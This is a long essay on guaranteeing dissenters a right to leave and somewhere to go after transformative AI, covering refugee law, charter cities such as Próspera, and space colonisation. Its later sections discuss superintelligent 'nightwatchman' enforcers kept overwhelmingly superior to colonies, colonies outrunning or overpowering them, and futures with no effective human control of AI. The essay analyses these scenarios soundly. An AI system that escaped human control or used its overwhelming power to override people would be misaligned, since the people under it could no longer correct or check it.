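Efforts to stop power from concentrating may fail, so it makes sense to give people a way to escape the control of whoever gains it. An exit right guarantees that people may leave a community or state and have somewhere to go. Most governments have agreed on paper that people may leave their country, but very few have promised to admit people leaving another, and advanced AI would probably make that promise harder to get.

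### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) says that people can respond to an organization that lets them down by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave makes complaints more effective. But departures can weaken protest, because the people who leave first are often those who care most and would have complained loudest. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and that neighboring countries helped those rulers by generously granting their critics asylum.

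He returned to the question in a 1993 essay on East Germany. For decades, the chance of reaching the West had drawn potential opponents out of the country. In 1989, though, exit and voice reinforced each other. When Hungary opened its border with Austria, thousands of East Germans left through it, and their departure helped prompt others to protest in the streets, some chanting that they were staying. So people who leave can help those who stay, but perhaps only if the government minds losing the people who leave.

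Some writers have proposed political orders based on the right to leave. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a framework in which people may found or join any community that will have them, and no community may impose its ideals on the others. A community can be very strict as long as its members may leave. Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), tolerates even deeply illiberal groups on that condition, and he thinks members remain free to leave even when leaving is very hard. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes communities on separate islands. A central authority, UniGov, keeps the islands from harming one another and enforces the right to leave.

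Nozick compares his framework to a competitive market in which communities bid for members much as firms bid for workers. In the idealized version, nobody gets more from a community than their presence is worth to its other members. A skilled doctor can therefore expect good terms almost anywhere, but someone whose presence is worth nothing to others can't expect any community to offer them terms. After transformative AI, most people could be in that position.

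### Who can actually leave

The political philosopher Susan Okin argued in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. A community may take a girl out of school early, marry her off young and teach her that obedience is a duty. She then has little money and few skills that outsiders want, and she may not be able to imagine another life. Her brother can leave more easily, so the community's leaders have more reason to listen to him. Okin also thought it unfair to make a woman choose between her rights and everyone she knows.

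Kukathas replies that a state with the power to reform family life in every minority group can use that power on harmless groups too, and that states have often treated minorities worse than those minorities treated their own members. William Galston, another political philosopher, accepts more of Okin's case. He thinks people are really free to leave only if they know about alternatives, can weigh them, have not been brainwashed and could cope with life outside. Ayelet Shachar, a legal scholar, would make leaving less necessary by splitting authority. For example, a religious court might decide whether a couple is married while a civil court divides their property.

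Kukathas's warning about intrusive reform will be more serious when a government can see into every home, but Galston's conditions mostly don't require such reform. Telling a girl about other ways to live and keeping a place open for her takes far less power than reforming her religion. A right to leave doesn't directly help farmed animals, and their defenders would need some way to keep arguing from abroad if they left.

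### What the law promises now

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most countries have joined, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may restrict this right by law where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. Article 12 also forbids states from arbitrarily refusing entry to their own people. It creates no general right to enter another country, as the UN committee that monitors the treaty confirmed in 1986.

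The 1951 Refugee Convention fills part of the gap. It protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. Many moral dissenters would qualify. But the Convention mainly forbids governments from sending refugees back into danger. That duty doesn't require governments to let refugees settle, and the Convention does little for people who can't get out. Governments can also stop refugees on the way. In 1993 the US Supreme Court ruled that the ban on returning refugees did not cover Haitians whom the Coast Guard intercepted at sea. A person who finds the majority's morals unbearable but doesn't face persecution has no claim under the Convention.

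Even an explicit duty to admit people can fail. In 2015 European Union governments voted to move up to 160,000 asylum seekers, mainly from Italy and Greece, to other member states within two years. They moved about 35,000, and Hungary and Poland took nobody. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that these two and the Czech Republic had broken the law, but the scheme had already expired and the ruling carried no fine.

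### Why countries have let dissenters in

Where no country had a duty to admit them, dissenters have depended on countries that wanted them, often as workers. Mennonites, a pacifist Protestant group, began leaving the Russian Empire in the 1870s when it ended their exemption from military service. Canada needed farmers for its prairies and promised them an exemption and their own schools. When provincial governments later pushed their children into English-language public schools, several thousand moved to Mexico in the 1920s. President Álvaro Obregón, who wanted farmers for the north, had offered them similar terms.

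A host that considers only its own interests admits someone when

W + P > K

W is the value of the dissenter's work, P is the value of anything else she brings, such as money, and K is the burden of hosting her, including trouble with voters and with the government she is leaving. Suppose W is 10, P is 2 and K is 8. The host gains 4 by admitting her. If machines reduce W to zero, the host loses 6. But if she arrives with an income that raises P to 9, the host gains 1 even though she never works.

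P can also include the embarrassment a defection causes a rival. The United States welcomed Soviet defectors during the Cold War partly because each one made Moscow look bad. That motive doesn't depend on labor, so it could survive automation as long as there are still rival powers.

Automation would also give governments less reason to stop dissenters from leaving. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after losing roughly three million people, many of them young and skilled. A government that no longer needs workers loses much less when they go, and may be glad to see dissenters leave. Some rulers would still keep people in because they fear what exiles might organize abroad or believe that making people stay saves their souls. Overall, leaving a country would probably become easier and entering another harder. But a government that doesn't mind losing people won't change its policies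 because they threaten to leave.

AI would also take over from border guards. On the night of November 9, 1989, Harald Jäger was in charge of passport control at Berlin's Bornholmer Strasse crossing. He faced a growing crowd, couldn't get clear orders and opened the gate. An automated border would have no officer who could make that choice. It could recognize every face, and a government that reads private messages could cancel a passport before its owner had told anyone of her plans. Similar software could help her. If its operators instructed it to admit everyone who qualifies, she would not have to bribe a guard or risk being turned away because he disliked her.

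### Starting somewhere new

Dissenters whom no country will accept could try to found a place of their own, but the record is discouraging. In 1972 a group of libertarians declared a republic on the Minerva Reefs in the South Pacific, and Tonga annexed the reefs within months. In 2019 the Thai navy towed away a floating home whose owners believed it lay outside Thai jurisdiction. The Mormons, who left the United States for Mexican territory in 1847, did better for a while, but the United States acquired that land the following year. In 1887 Congress dissolved their church's corporation and authorized the seizure of much of its property, and in 1890 the church gave up plural marriage.

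The most ambitious recent attempts are charter cities, new settlements with their own laws on land that a host state sets aside. Honduras has gone further with them than most countries. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a critical history, recounts that the Honduran Congress first authorized such cities in 2011, following ideas that the American economist Paul Romer promoted. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in October 2012. Congress removed the four judges who had ruled against it that December, then passed a similar scheme under a new name in January 2013. The new zones, or ZEDEs, could have their own regulations, courts and taxes.

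The best known is Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. Its developers planned to earn money by selling land and charging residents for governance. They thought they had strong legal protection, and Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) gives the company's account of it. Under the ZEDE law, existing rights would survive any repeal for at least ten years. A treaty with Kuwait guaranteed Kuwaiti investors 50 years of stability, and the company argues that other rules extended the same term to everyone who invested in a ZEDE. The company also had its own stability agreement with the state.

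Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 on a platform that included repealing the ZEDE law, and Congress repealed it in April 2022. In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the whole framework unconstitutional. The ruling barred new zones but left the fate of existing ones unclear, as Stabroek News' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024) reported. The company accuses Castro's government of stacking that court, and the zones' critics make a similar complaint about the removal of judges in 2012. Whichever side is right, a charter gives dissenters little protection if a change of judges can create or end it.

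The company's remaining protection came from abroad. It took Honduras to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that hears investors' claims against states. It first sought more than $10 billion, about a third of the country's annual output according to The Intercept (2024). By October 2025 it was asking for either its rights back or $1.63 billion. Honduras withdrew from ICSID in 2024, but a new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the convention again in March 2026 to reassure investors, although Indigenous and human rights groups objected. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) describes their objections. The case was still running in May 2026, when ICSID's *Procedural Order No 7* (2026) invited outsiders to apply to make submissions.

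Próspera's position was still unclear in late 2026. According to Pineda (2026) in *Próspera*, an editorial that condemns the deal, the economy minister signed an agreement in July recognizing Próspera as a go-between with foreign investors. In September the attorney general objected when Próspera appointed its own civil prosecutor, Lopez (2026) reported in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*. His office then filed a criminal complaint accusing Próspera executives of treason and usurping public functions, according to Quintero (2026) in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*. That same month, Cruz (2026) still described the zones as legally void in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*. Yet Próspera still does business there, and in July it agreed a biotechnology partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck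 KGaA.

Próspera's founders set out to attract investment, not to shelter a moral minority. In Bloomberg Law's *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare*, Romer said it had become "like a gated community". Próspera has lasted this long partly because its owners could bring an expensive treaty claim against a government that wants foreign money. Poor religious dissenters with the same charter would have had much less to bargain with. Próspera also affects people already living nearby. The company points to the jobs and running water it brought to the neighboring village of Crawfish Rock, while Pineda objects that it plans to expand into the mainland territory of the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people, without consulting them.

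### Sealed in or absorbed

Founding a community is not enough to preserve a choice between communities. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) updates Nozick's framework for a world with advanced AI and sorts possible futures by two variables. Cultural integrity is how well a community keeps its way of life as children grow up and newcomers arrive. Permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its boundary.

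| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| **High integrity** | Enclosure: every community seals itself off | Meta-utopia: communities stay distinct and people move between them |
| **Low integrity** | Collapse: cultures decay and nothing from outside revives them | Takeover: one culture absorbs all the others |

Exit fails under enclosure because nobody can get out, and under takeover because everywhere people could go is much the same. The obvious defense against takeover leads toward enclosure. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote the part of the article on this "symmetry problem", observes that a community that closes its borders and filters its news to protect its culture also traps its members and suppresses dissent. He leaves open whether such defenses can be selective enough to avoid this. Ramsahoye adds a worse possibility, in which rulers use AI to shape people's values so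 that they never want to leave.

The problem looks more manageable once permeability is split into three policies: letting people out, letting people in and letting information through. A small community can reasonably refuse most newcomers while letting its members read what they like and leave if they choose. The Amish live surrounded by American society, and by most estimates more than four-fifths of their children still join the church. Okin would have pointed out that those children usually leave school at about fourteen, as the US Supreme Court has allowed since 1972, and that this makes life outside harder. Persuasion by advanced AI may also be much harder to resist than anything the Amish have faced so far.

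Splitting up permeability doesn't solve the problem of entry, though. If every community has a good reason to limit newcomers, people are free to leave any of them but have nowhere to go. Ramsahoye's design includes freedom of entry as well as exit, but it relies on a democratic world federation to enforce both, and building one would be a huge task to complete before anyone could use the right to leave.

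### Six clauses

States or communities willing to sign a more modest agreement could start with the following terms. The terms don't settle what every community must be forbidden to do to its members, because those prohibitions must bind even those that refuse to sign.

1. Someone must admit the leaver. Any adult whom no other place accepts within, say, ninety days may settle in a host named in advance. Each signatory takes a share of such people in proportion to its resources and pays a deposit at the start, which it forfeits if it refuses. The EU's scheme had shares but no deposit.
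2. She keeps an income. If most people live on public payments or dividends from AI companies, a payment that stops at the border can hold them as firmly as a wall. An outside fund should therefore pay her a basic income wherever she lives. Communal property is more difficult. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court decided that men expelled from a Hutterite farming colony had no claim to a share of its assets, although they had worked there for years. Dividing up the farm could have ruined those who stayed, which is another reason to pay leavers from outside.
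3. She knows what else exists. Residents can talk privately with people who have left and can read what they publish. If an AI assistant controlled by the community is her only guide to the outside, this clause has failed.
4. Children get a real choice. They receive an education they could use elsewhere, meet regularly with an adult from outside, and may leave at a fixed age. Nozick conceded that children were a hard case, since parents may want to hide the very alternatives their children need to hear about. A parent who leaves also needs a custody ruling from a court that the community doesn't control, or she may have to choose between her freedom and her children.
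5. Nobody may punish her for leaving. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their higher education, and it largely stopped collecting the charge the next year as the US Congress threatened to withhold trade benefits. A clause should forbid such charges and any retaliation against relatives, though ordinary debts would still follow her. It should also let her return, because people who come back bring what they have learned with them.
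6. Groups may found new communities. They receive land and resources in proportion to their numbers, with the consent of people already living there. An outside court has to approve any change to the charter that the host or the founders want.

The income clause is probably the most important, because it gives hosts a reason to want people whose work has no value. It is also the easiest to abuse, because if it covered entire fortunes, rich people could use it to escape taxes that support everybody else. Limiting it to a guaranteed basic income would avoid most of that problem and still help Okin's girl, who has no fortune to move.

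### A place without advanced AI

Some of the dissent after transformative AI will be about AI itself, and people who object to it may have nowhere to go that doesn't run on it. The forum post *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes that anyone who lets AI systems improve themselves until they outpace humanity ("fooming") should guarantee every person now alive the option of moving to a galaxy without AGI (AI with abilities as general as a human's). The only exception would be whatever AGI is needed to enforce the ban. Residents would wake on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Ideally, the pre-AGI version of each person would make the choice, so that AI could not influence it. Nobody outside could interfere afterward, even if the galaxy became fascist or practiced torture on a vast scale.

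The post argues that this drawback is acceptable because there are roughly ten reachable galaxies for every person alive. Even if each person controlled only a thousandth of an equal share, a hundred people could pool theirs to control a whole galaxy. The ban could instead last 100 or 1,000 years, which would also make it easier to define, because nobody would have to say what counts as AI in the distant future.

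The author puts the chance of people actually getting such shares below 1% and offers the proposal largely as a test for anyone confident that self-improving AI would go well, since they should also be confident that it could keep this promise. The challenge is fair because the enforcing AI would have to remain more capable than the residents forever while doing almost nothing else. Residents who left because they didn't want to live with AI would be in the odd position of relying on a far more powerful system to leave them alone.

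The proposal gives a generous exit right to the people who choose it, but their children could neither leave nor find out what they were missing. It would produce Ramsahoye's enclosure by design. One reply to the post raises the concern that humanity would split among millions of galaxies according to how much AI each person could tolerate, and suggests shielding people from AI without isolating them from one another. A region on Earth that bans advanced AI but allows visits, letters and departures would come closer to that. It would need neighbors with advanced AI to defend it, or at least not attack it, and its residents might want medicines from those neighbors.

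### Who would have to honor it

Everything depends on the first clause, so the enforcement test is best put to whoever has to admit people.

| Distribution of power | Who must act | What it costs them | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many rivals | At least one rival | Housing, services and a quarrel with the government people are leaving | They lose a deposit, if they paid one |
| One leading state with working internal checks | Officials who grant and respect a self-governing region | Land and some control | Courts can overrule them |
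| One unchecked group | The group itself | Little, if it wants dissenters gone | Nothing |
| No effective human control | AI systems | It depends on their goals | Nothing that humans can do |

Exit works best among many rivals because a single willing host can be enough. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 punished anyone who helped people escape slavery with up to $1,000 in fines and six months in prison. It paid the commissioners who ruled on accused fugitives $10 for sending a person back and $5 for setting them free. Thousands of people still reached safety in Canada, where the British authorities generally refused to return them. But rivals can agree to return one another's dissidents, and AI would make such an agreement easier to police. A designer should therefore look for several hosts with different interests and get their deposits early.

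A leading state with working courts could protect a self-governing region quite well, but the region would have little other protection if the courts failed. Honduras's desire for investment gave it a reason to return to international arbitration. A state that leads the world in AI might need nothing from foreigners, and no outside tribunal could then put much pressure on it.

An unchecked group might willingly grant the right to leave, because sending dissenters to a remote settlement silences them almost as well as prison and causes less trouble. The settlement could last a long time, but if its ideas began to win over the group's supporters, the group could cut off its messages or close it down. Pennsylvania's Quakers could write to Quakers in London, who could petition Parliament, but exiles under an unchecked group might have no way to write home, and their friends there might have nobody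 to petition.

Dissenters should bargain over admission while other countries still want migrants' work. The Mennonites obtained their promises because Canada needed farmers, and they lost their schools about forty years later, when Canada needed them less. They could then move to Mexico because it needed farmers too. After transformative AI, if a host broke its promise, there might be no other country willing to make the same one, so a third party has to hold the deposit before the first person leaves.

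## Setting the rules that every separate community must obey

A right to leave doesn't protect people whose community refuses to let them go, or outsiders its weapons could kill. A few rules therefore have to bind even communities that never agreed to them. But anyone strong enough to enforce those rules on every community could probably also silence dissenters in all of them.

### The argument for watching everyone

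The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a universal enforcer in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built one with some metal, glass and an electric current. Very few people want to destroy a city, but in a population of billions, a few would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

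Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no world authority can make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that some would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them too.

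To show what prevention might involve, Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones record continuously, software scans for signs of weapon-making, and human officers review anything suspicious. The software could blur bodies and hide faces until an investigation needed them. Bostrom presents the tag as something survival might require, not as a policy for today, and admits that such surveillance could help a despot.

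The semi-anarchic condition closely resembles the conditions that sheltered the abolitionists. Their government could monitor little of what people did, and no single power ruled everywhere. The variety of motives that worries Bostrom also produces moral minorities. Bostrom's hypothesis may be false, but nobody can rule it out in advance. How much surveillance it would justify depends on how hard the weapon is to make. If people could make it in a kitchen, someone would have to monitor private homes, but that would be unnecessary if making it took a plant the size of a city.

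### What belongs on the list

A long list of prohibitions would make every community live by the majority's morals. A rule should bind every community only if it covers a harm that nobody can repair or that the victims can't escape, and only if an enforcer can detect breaches without judging anyone's opinions. A ban on engineered plagues qualifies, and so does a ban on slavery, since enslaved people can't leave. A ban on ordinary theft doesn't, because a local court can deal with it.

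Each draft rule can also be tested by imagining how the British majority of 1780 would have applied it. They could have used a ban on endangering public order against the abolitionists. A rule protecting property would have protected slaveholders, since colonial law treated enslaved people as property. A ban on holding people captive would have protected enslaved people, but only if the majority had counted them as people. People today may be making the same kind of mistake about animals or digital minds, so later generations need some way to amend the rules.

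### Space as a refuge

Distance would protect dissenters, so communities that live far enough apart might seem to need no common rules. The investor Peter Thiel wrote in 2009 that outer space offers a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics". According to Kevin Kohler, past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, and one to the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million.

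Distance would protect a colony's rulers just as well. Suppose a colony 100 light-years away starts enslaving its children. Earth would find out a century later, and rescuers would need at least another century to arrive. If defenders have the advantage in space warfare, the rescuers would probably lose. Pennsylvania's Quakers could influence London because letters crossed the Atlantic in weeks, but a distant colony might commit serious wrongs for many generations before anyone outside could object.

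Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) uses "galactic anarchy" to mean a future in which every colony governs itself completely. It identifies three dangers. Colonies might waste much of the available resources in a race to claim them. One might trigger a physical catastrophe such as vacuum decay, which would destroy everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. The essay cites Damon Binder, who thinks there is about a 25% chance that the most advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay. A colony might also create suffering on a scale far beyond factory farming.

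With enough colonies, even a rare failure becomes almost certain to happen somewhere. If each colony has a one-in-a-million chance of turning to mass cruelty, a million independent colonies have a 63% chance of at least one case, and ten million have a 99.995% chance. This reasoning doesn't apply to vacuum decay, because if physics rules it out, no number of colonies can cause it.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

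Forethought proposes sending an enforcer with the colonists. It takes the name from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which enforces contracts, protects property, defends people from attack and does nothing else. The scheme has six parts:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a nightwatchman, a superintelligent AI system. Launches may have to wait until people have thought carefully about its rules. Slow probes, or those that can't build copies of themselves, could safely go without one. Sending it after a fast probe would be too late, because the colony might outrun or overpower it.
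2. The nightwatchman keeps overwhelming superiority over the colony. It monitors heavy industry and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its goals or can't interfere with it.
3. It lets no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself, and it enforces any limits on racing.
4. It prevents breaches of a universal code, which requires colonists to respect property rights and forbids them to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. This probably means auditing how they use their computers.
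5. If two distant colonies want a binding contract, it can check that each keeps its side. Without it, someone on Earth who traded with Andromeda could wait two million years to learn of a fraud. It might also collect taxes for shared projects.
6. It accepts new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a universal vote or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe.

Otherwise, colonists govern themselves. The nightwatchmen have to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, over all colonies and the whole future, is well below one. With a million colonies, the chance of each colony's nightwatchman ever failing would have to be far below one in a million.

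The last step is the weakest for moral dissent. Forethought expects few updates about physical dangers, because scientists should have found most of them before the first launch. But people may recognize a moral error much later, as they did with slavery. A campaign to add a ban on it to the code would have to win a vote across enormous distances, and some colonies would never hear the result, because the farthest ones will stop receiving messages as the universe expands.

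The code also leaves out most of what dissenters need. A colony's rulers could jail every critic and forbid anyone to leave, all without creating astronomical suffering. If the property rule applied within colonies and the rulers owned everything, the nightwatchman might have to put down a revolt. Adding a right to leave would help, and the nightwatchman already controls departures.

Forethought itself raises several objections to the scheme. The scheme locks in a code, which could stop moral progress if it is too broad or too hard to change. If the code is too narrow or too easy to change, rogue colonies will evade or rewrite it. The essay argues that some lock-in is unavoidable and that the scheme may be close to the minimum needed to prevent catastrophe.

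A shared design also means that one bug could compromise every colony at once. Using different designs reduces that risk but makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, ten independent designs have about a 10% chance of including a bad one but almost no chance of all being bad. Different designs are therefore better for preventing cruelty, where a failure stays local, and worse for preventing vacuum decay, where one failure kills everyone. This is a reason to give the two jobs to separate systems, though those systems would then have to share control of the force.

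The third objection is surveillance. The nightwatchman might have to watch every large industrial site, and some people would value the future less for that reason alone. Forethought hopes it wouldn't need to watch individuals, which Bostrom's tags would do. Nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. But most of the lives ever lived might come after that point, and nothing would then protect those people from cruelty within their own galaxy.

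The authors would probably oppose the whole scheme without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. They don't think any government today should have such power, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. They expect engineers will eventually be able to prove that an AI system stays within a precise task. But such a proof would show only that the system follows its specification, not that the specification defines suffering correctly or that whoever sends the updates has the right to do so.

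### Who gets the galaxies

The nightwatchman idea comes up briefly in a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). The project recommends but doesn't predict the scenario, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and people later divide up space. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team moved this material out of the main text because auctions of galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington.

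The plan gives people claims to space resources, which they can trade for assets on Earth, possibly after a waiting period. It also considers releasing 10% of resources at first, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium, and giving 10% to people who behaved altruistically. A forum post, *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, objects that most people would sell their claims cheaply, as Russians did with their privatization vouchers in the 1990s, leaving a few buyers owning most of space forever. It suggests banning sales or leaving most resources unallocated. Another post, *on owning galaxies*, prompted a debate about whether property rights would survive superintelligence.

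For dissenters, gradual release is the most attractive part of the plan because a minority that forms three centuries from now could still claim a share. But one reader pointed out that it also rewards groups that multiply. If later shares go to individuals, a sect that doubles every twenty years will be entitled to 32 times as many after a century.

The plan bans slavery and torture everywhere, with the caveat that a superintelligence might have to work out exactly what the bans cover. Readers worried about what the bans miss. One thought a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define. Another expected believers to tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and others to do the same to prove their loyalty. Such a community would obey both bans, yet its members might never change their minds. One suggested remedy was to forbid people from making permanent commitments unless they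 know something about what they are giving up.

A reader who defended the plan said it doesn't specify exit rights but might enforce some. Exit rights would probably do more good than a ban on brainwashing. An inspector can check whether a young woman has spoken privately with outsiders and had a real offer of somewhere else to live, but can't easily tell whether her beliefs are her own.

### If one country controls the way out

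All these plans assume that many groups can reach space. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) distinguish two ways an early leader could keep others out. In a soft lock-out, the leader fills useful orbits with data centers and claims the best sites on the Moon. They estimate that this would add $49–73 billion, or roughly 5–7%, to the cost of a rival presence worth about $1 trillion, which would slow rivals but not stop them.

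In a hard lock-out, weapons in orbit destroy other countries' rockets as they take off. Stone and colleagues estimate that an attempt would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years, if rivals kept to today's fixed launch sites. The United States could afford that. Its planned Golden Dome missile defense has similar capabilities and an estimated cost of about $1.2 trillion over the same period.

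Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, argue that the American missile defense plan is unworkable as well as too expensive. If they are right, a hard lock-out looks less plausible too, though stopping occasional launches from known sites may be easier than stopping a mass missile attack. Rivals could also respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites, as Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

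The United States may not need to shoot anything down to stop a group from leaving. SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity, so most groups that wanted to leave would need an American launch. The United States also already has weapons in orbit. *Spacepower without ownership* (Moalem, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official publicly confirmed this for the first time in September 2026. A religious minority would probably never own a rocket, so it would depend on whoever sold it seats to reach its refuge.

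Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that a country or company that seized the solar system's resources could become more powerful than the rest of the world combined. It recommends building an international understanding that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 rules out such "seizers keepers" grabs. It also points to Intelsat, the international satellite organization, which began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after the talks began. Countries other than the United States found it easier to join because the first terms were temporary. A universal code could also start as an interim agreement, one that expires before the first probes leave.

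### Inspectors who learn only one fact

Forethought points to structured transparency as a way to keep a nightwatchman within its task. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues developed the concept in a 2020 paper. The aim is to let someone use information for an agreed purpose and for nothing else. A bomb-sniffing dog, for example, shows whether a suitcase contains explosives without revealing what else is inside.

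In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a more precise version for nuclear disarmament. Inspectors beam neutrons through a warhead to check that it is genuine. Beforehand, the country that owns the warhead secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the expected image. If the warhead matches a reference warhead, its image and the negative cancel out and the inspectors see a blank, so they learn that it matches without learning anything about its design.

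How well this works depends on the rule:

| Rule | What inspectors must find out | Would a narrow check work? |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons that threaten everyone | Whether certain materials or plants exist | Yes, if the weapon needs heavy industry |
| No unapproved probes | What is about to launch | Yes |
| No holding people captive | Whether each resident has had a private chance to leave | Mostly, if inspectors can meet everyone |
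| No torture | What happens in homes, prisons and computers | Poorly |
| No brainwashing | Why people believe what they believe | Hardly at all |

The rules that protect people from their own community need the most intrusive checks. Private interviews with people who might want to leave can replace some of that surveillance, because they let victims report abuse themselves. Animals and many digital minds can't do that. For digital minds, a possible substitute is an audit that proves how little suffering a community's computers produce and reveals nothing else. But someone would first have to define suffering precisely enough for software to measure it.

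Even a narrow check can expose many innocent people through false alarms. Suppose inspectors scan ten million workshops, ten of which are building a forbidden weapon, and the scanner wrongly flags one innocent workshop in a thousand. It will flag about 10,000 innocent workshops along with the ten guilty ones. If every alarm leads to a full search, a government that wants to search dissidents can do so by making the scanner slightly less accurate.

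The more serious problem is that someone could update software that reports whether a building contains a bomb so that it reports whether the building contains a meeting. Equipment that can physically detect only one thing is much safer than a general AI system instructed to report only one thing. Structured transparency also limits only what the enforcer reveals, so a nightwatchman with overwhelming force could still crush a street protest without any secret information.

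Rival powers can deter one another's inspectors from abusing their access. When American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988, each side could retaliate if the other did so. A leading state with strong courts might let judges block a new inspection question, whereas an unchecked group would choose the questions itself. The nightwatchman is meant to be unchallengeable within its colony, so colonists would have these protections only if its designers had built them in before launch.

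One compromise is to separate inspection from enforcement. Inspectors would have no weapons, and several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone used force. That would make abuse much harder, but a plague might spread before they all agreed. For slavery or torture, the delay is probably worth accepting because people can still rescue the survivors. The case for an enforcer that nobody can overrule is strongest for weapons that could kill everyone before a second body had voted, and even then the enforcer should have power only over those weapons.

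## Keeping private communication possible

An enforcer that searched only for weapons would have no reason to open a letter like William Tuke's. But police want to search for much else, above all evidence of child abuse, and software can now read everyone's mail to find it. The privacy that hides abusers also lets dissenters organize, so a designer has to decide which kinds of access to allow.

### What has to stay hidden

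John Prideaux advised his Plymouth neighbor to meet privately before the public meeting. A hostile magistrate would have wanted to know what the draft resolutions said, whom the organizers had written to, who had written any unsigned handbill, and which house they met in. Dissenters still have to hide these four kinds of information (content, contacts, identity and location), and anyone who learns one can often infer another.

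Contacts alone can reveal a great deal. In 2013 the sociologist Kieran Healy took membership lists for seven political groups in Boston before the American Revolution, covering 254 people. He made a table with a row for each person and a column for each group, then multiplied it by its transpose to count the groups that each pair of people shared. Paul Revere stood out as the person who best connected the groups, even though Healy used nothing the members had written.

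Location data is just as revealing. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing four places a person had been, and when, was enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Leaving the phone at home gives less protection where cameras use facial recognition.

### What three tools hide

End-to-end encryption hides the content of messages. Each phone creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it shares. Each phone then combines its own private key with the other phone's public key. Both arrive at the same secret number, which they use to scramble messages. The company carrying the messages sees only public keys and scrambled text. Signal, a nonprofit messaging service, also changes its keys constantly, so someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read last year's messages.

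The company may still know who wrote to whom and when, depending on what it chooses to record. When a US grand jury demanded a user's records from Signal in 2016, Signal could provide only the date the account was created and the date it last connected.

Other networks hide who is communicating with whom. Tor, a free network run by volunteers, wraps each message in three layers of encryption and passes it through three computers, each of which removes one layer. The first computer knows the sender and the last knows the destination, but none knows both. Someone who watches the traffic at both ends can still link sender and destination by timing. Mix networks make this harder by delaying and shuffling messages and adding fake ones, which also makes them slower and more expensive. Both kinds of network need many users to hide any one of them. In 2013 a Harvard student sent a bomb threat through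 Tor, and investigators found him because the university's records showed he had used Tor on its wireless network shortly beforehand.

AI adds a problem that neither tool solves. If one person can run a million convincing fake people, an open forum will fill up with them. Demanding everyone's name would fix that but would end anonymous dissent. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a credential that proves its holder is human without showing which human. One way to build it has four steps:

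1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one.
2. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone combines the number with the forum's name to make a pseudonym. It also produces a mathematical proof that an issuer signed the number behind the pseudonym.
4. If she comes back, she gets the same pseudonym, so the forum can ban her or count her vote once. Another forum sees a different pseudonym, and nobody can link the two mathematically, even if both forums and the issuer pool their records.

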